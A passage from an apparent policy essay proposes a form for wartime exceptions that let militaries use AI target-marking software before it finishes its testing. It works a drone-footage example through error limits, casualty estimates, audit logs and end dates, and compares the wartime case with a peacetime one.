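1. The threat, described closely enough for an outsider to tell when it has passed.
2. The exact test that the military will skip, and for which version of the system.
3. The official who approves the exception, who should not be the person asking for it. (The Romans had a similar rule. A consul who appointed a dictator could not appoint himself.)
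4. The permitted use, by place, task and conditions.
5. The safeguards that replace the test, including an error rate at which use stops.
6. A log of uses as well as failures, which a reviewer outside the ministry can read.
7. An end date, after which the exception lapses unless someone signs a new one.
8. The date by which testers will carry out the skipped test, with money and staff for it.

The last term gives AI exceptions an advantage over most emergency powers. Poland's constitution allows a state of emergency only one extension, and Ackerman criticises this limit because the emergency then ends in law even if the danger continues. An exception that skips a test avoids this problem, because testers can still run the test during the war. If the system passes, the military can keep using it without an exception, and if it fails, officials know what they would risk by keeping it.

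### A request during an attack

Suppose an invading army is advancing along a wide front. The defenders' drones film far more vehicles than analysts can examine, so the defenders want software that marks the military ones for their gunners and drone crews. The software has passed its trials in clear daylight but still has to pass trials in smoke and at night, which will take 56 days. The table shows how the defending army and a ministry in a country at peace might each fill in the form for this software.

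| Term | Country under attack | Country at peace |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | The present offensive on the eastern front | Competition with a rival |
| Test skipped | Smoke and night trials, version 3.1 | Any test that delays fielding |
| Approving official | Deputy defence minister | The programme's own board |
| Use | Daylight, including smoke, in districts that civilians have largely left | All missions |
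| Safeguards | An officer spends two minutes on each mark; use stops after 14 wrong marks in seven days' checks | Existing procedures |
| Log | Every mark and decision; parliament's auditor reads it weekly | Internal |
| End | Day 60, or earlier if the offensive stops | When no longer needed |
| Skipped test | Starts on day 1, ends on day 56 | When resources allow |

We can check the army's numbers against one another. In the daylight trials, the software marked 90% of military vehicles and wrongly marked 2% of civilian ones. If the drones film 1,000 vehicles a day, 900 of them military and 100 civilian, the software would make 812 marks a day at those rates, two of them wrong. At two minutes per mark, that is 27 hours of work a day, so the army would need four officers, each working just under seven hours.

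If the officers catch three out of four wrong marks and the army attacks every vehicle they confirm, the army will hit a civilian vehicle every other day. With two people in each vehicle, the software's errors will kill an average of one person a day. If its correct marks save ten people a day, the net gain is nine lives a day. Waiting 56 days for the trials would then mean about 500 more deaths, so the deputy minister should approve the request.

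Nobody knows the error rate in smoke, but the same calculation shows how high it could be before the exception did more harm than good. Each wrong mark causes half a death on average, so the harm would equal the benefit at 20 wrong marks a day, which is 20% of the civilian vehicles, or ten times the rate in clear daylight. Without the officers' check, each wrong mark would cause two deaths, and the harm would equal the benefit at 5%. The army should therefore test the officers too, by slipping in pictures of civilian vehicles with false marks and counting how many they reject.

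The error limit has to be low enough to stop the software before it reaches break-even, when about 2.4% of all marks are wrong. A second team checks 200 randomly chosen marks a day against later pictures, or 1,400 a week, and the limit is 14 wrong marks a week, or 1% of the sample. At the daylight error rate, the team would find three or four wrong marks a week and would hardly ever stop the software by chance. If smoke raised the share of wrong marks to 2%, the team would find about four a day and reach the limit on the fourth day.

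Restricting the software to nearly empty districts matters even more. On a road where 900 of the 1,000 vehicles carry refugees, the same software, working just as accurately, would mark 90 vehicles correctly and 18 wrongly. Its errors would kill about nine people a day. It might save one person a day, because there would be only a ninth as many military vehicles to find.

Sixty days leaves the deputy minister four days to read the trial results. If bad weather delays the trials, the minister could allow one 30-day extension after seeing the results so far. This borrows Ackerman's idea that each renewal should be harder to get, but doesn't require parliament to vote on a piece of software. A new version of the software would need a new request.

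### The same request in peacetime

The ministry's entries in the right-hand column are vague. A better drafter could fix that, but the ministry would have more difficulty supplying the numbers. Without fighting, the software saves nobody during the 56 days of testing. If the chance of war is 1% a year, the chance that one starts in that period is about 0.15%. A war that began halfway through would leave 28 days in which the software could save a net nine lives a day. Multiplying that total by the chance of war gives an expected saving of about 0.4 of a life.

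Even this is too generous, because the ministry could submit the army's version of the form on the day war broke out. Untested software would also hurt hardly anyone in peacetime, since nobody is firing at what it marks. The ministry gains only if war comes within the next two months, because soldiers in a later war would be better off with software that has been through the smoke trials.

The ministry may have a good reason for wanting the software now, such as letting officers practise with it. Officers can practise in exercises without live weapons. Asking to use the software only for that is a much smaller request and may not require an exception.

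A dishonest applicant could write that war is certain next month. No form can prevent that, but a false forecast with a name and a date on it is easier to expose than a general claim that the world is dangerous.

### Secrecy, haste and deference

The form can stay secret if its reviewer has a security clearance. This addresses an objection officials may raise, that an enemy who read the form would learn exactly where the software is weak. In the example, the smoke trials are a real secret because an enemy could respond by making smoke. The inspector general's advisory on unprotected sites shows that a cleared office can examine a secret weakness and publish a version with the dangerous parts blacked out. The same office is already examining drone defences, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Interoperability of DoW Counter-Unmanned Aircraft Systems (C-UAS)*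 (2026). It first announced a review of whether the services follow the task force's policy, but in June it retitled this as a review of whether the systems work together, which may leave less room for looking at shortcuts. A ministry could also publish how many exceptions are in force and how many have passed their end date, which would reveal very little to an enemy.

Commanders have a stronger complaint, which is that nobody can fill in a form while missiles are arriving. But most of the form can be prepared beforehand. The developers know which tests are unfinished, and staff can write the safeguards and the error limit in peacetime, leaving only the threat, the place and the dates blank. In an emergency that nobody foresaw, a commander could act first and submit the form within 72 hours. This gives Gross's idea a limited role, because the commander breaks the rule openly and somebody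 else soon decides whether to approve. Ackerman uses similar reasoning to allow a week of unilateral power.

Reviewers also tend to defer to the government in wartime. Ackerman cites Hugo Black, a Supreme Court justice famous for defending civil liberties, who wrote the 1944 judgment upholding the measures against Japanese Americans. If Black could misjudge a danger so badly, a ministry's auditor may do no better. Bright's transfer also won't encourage officials to object.

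The best protection is to depend less on the reviewer's courage. If the exception lapses on day 60 unless the minister renews it, an auditor who keeps quiet doesn't prolong it. The 14-error limit helps in the same way, because the army agreed to it before anyone knew the count. Choosing the auditor from a list drawn up by the opposition would also help because, as Ackerman argues about his committees, opposition politicians have something to gain from finding mistakes. A government could still ignore its own end dates, but the auditor could then show parliament the expired form.
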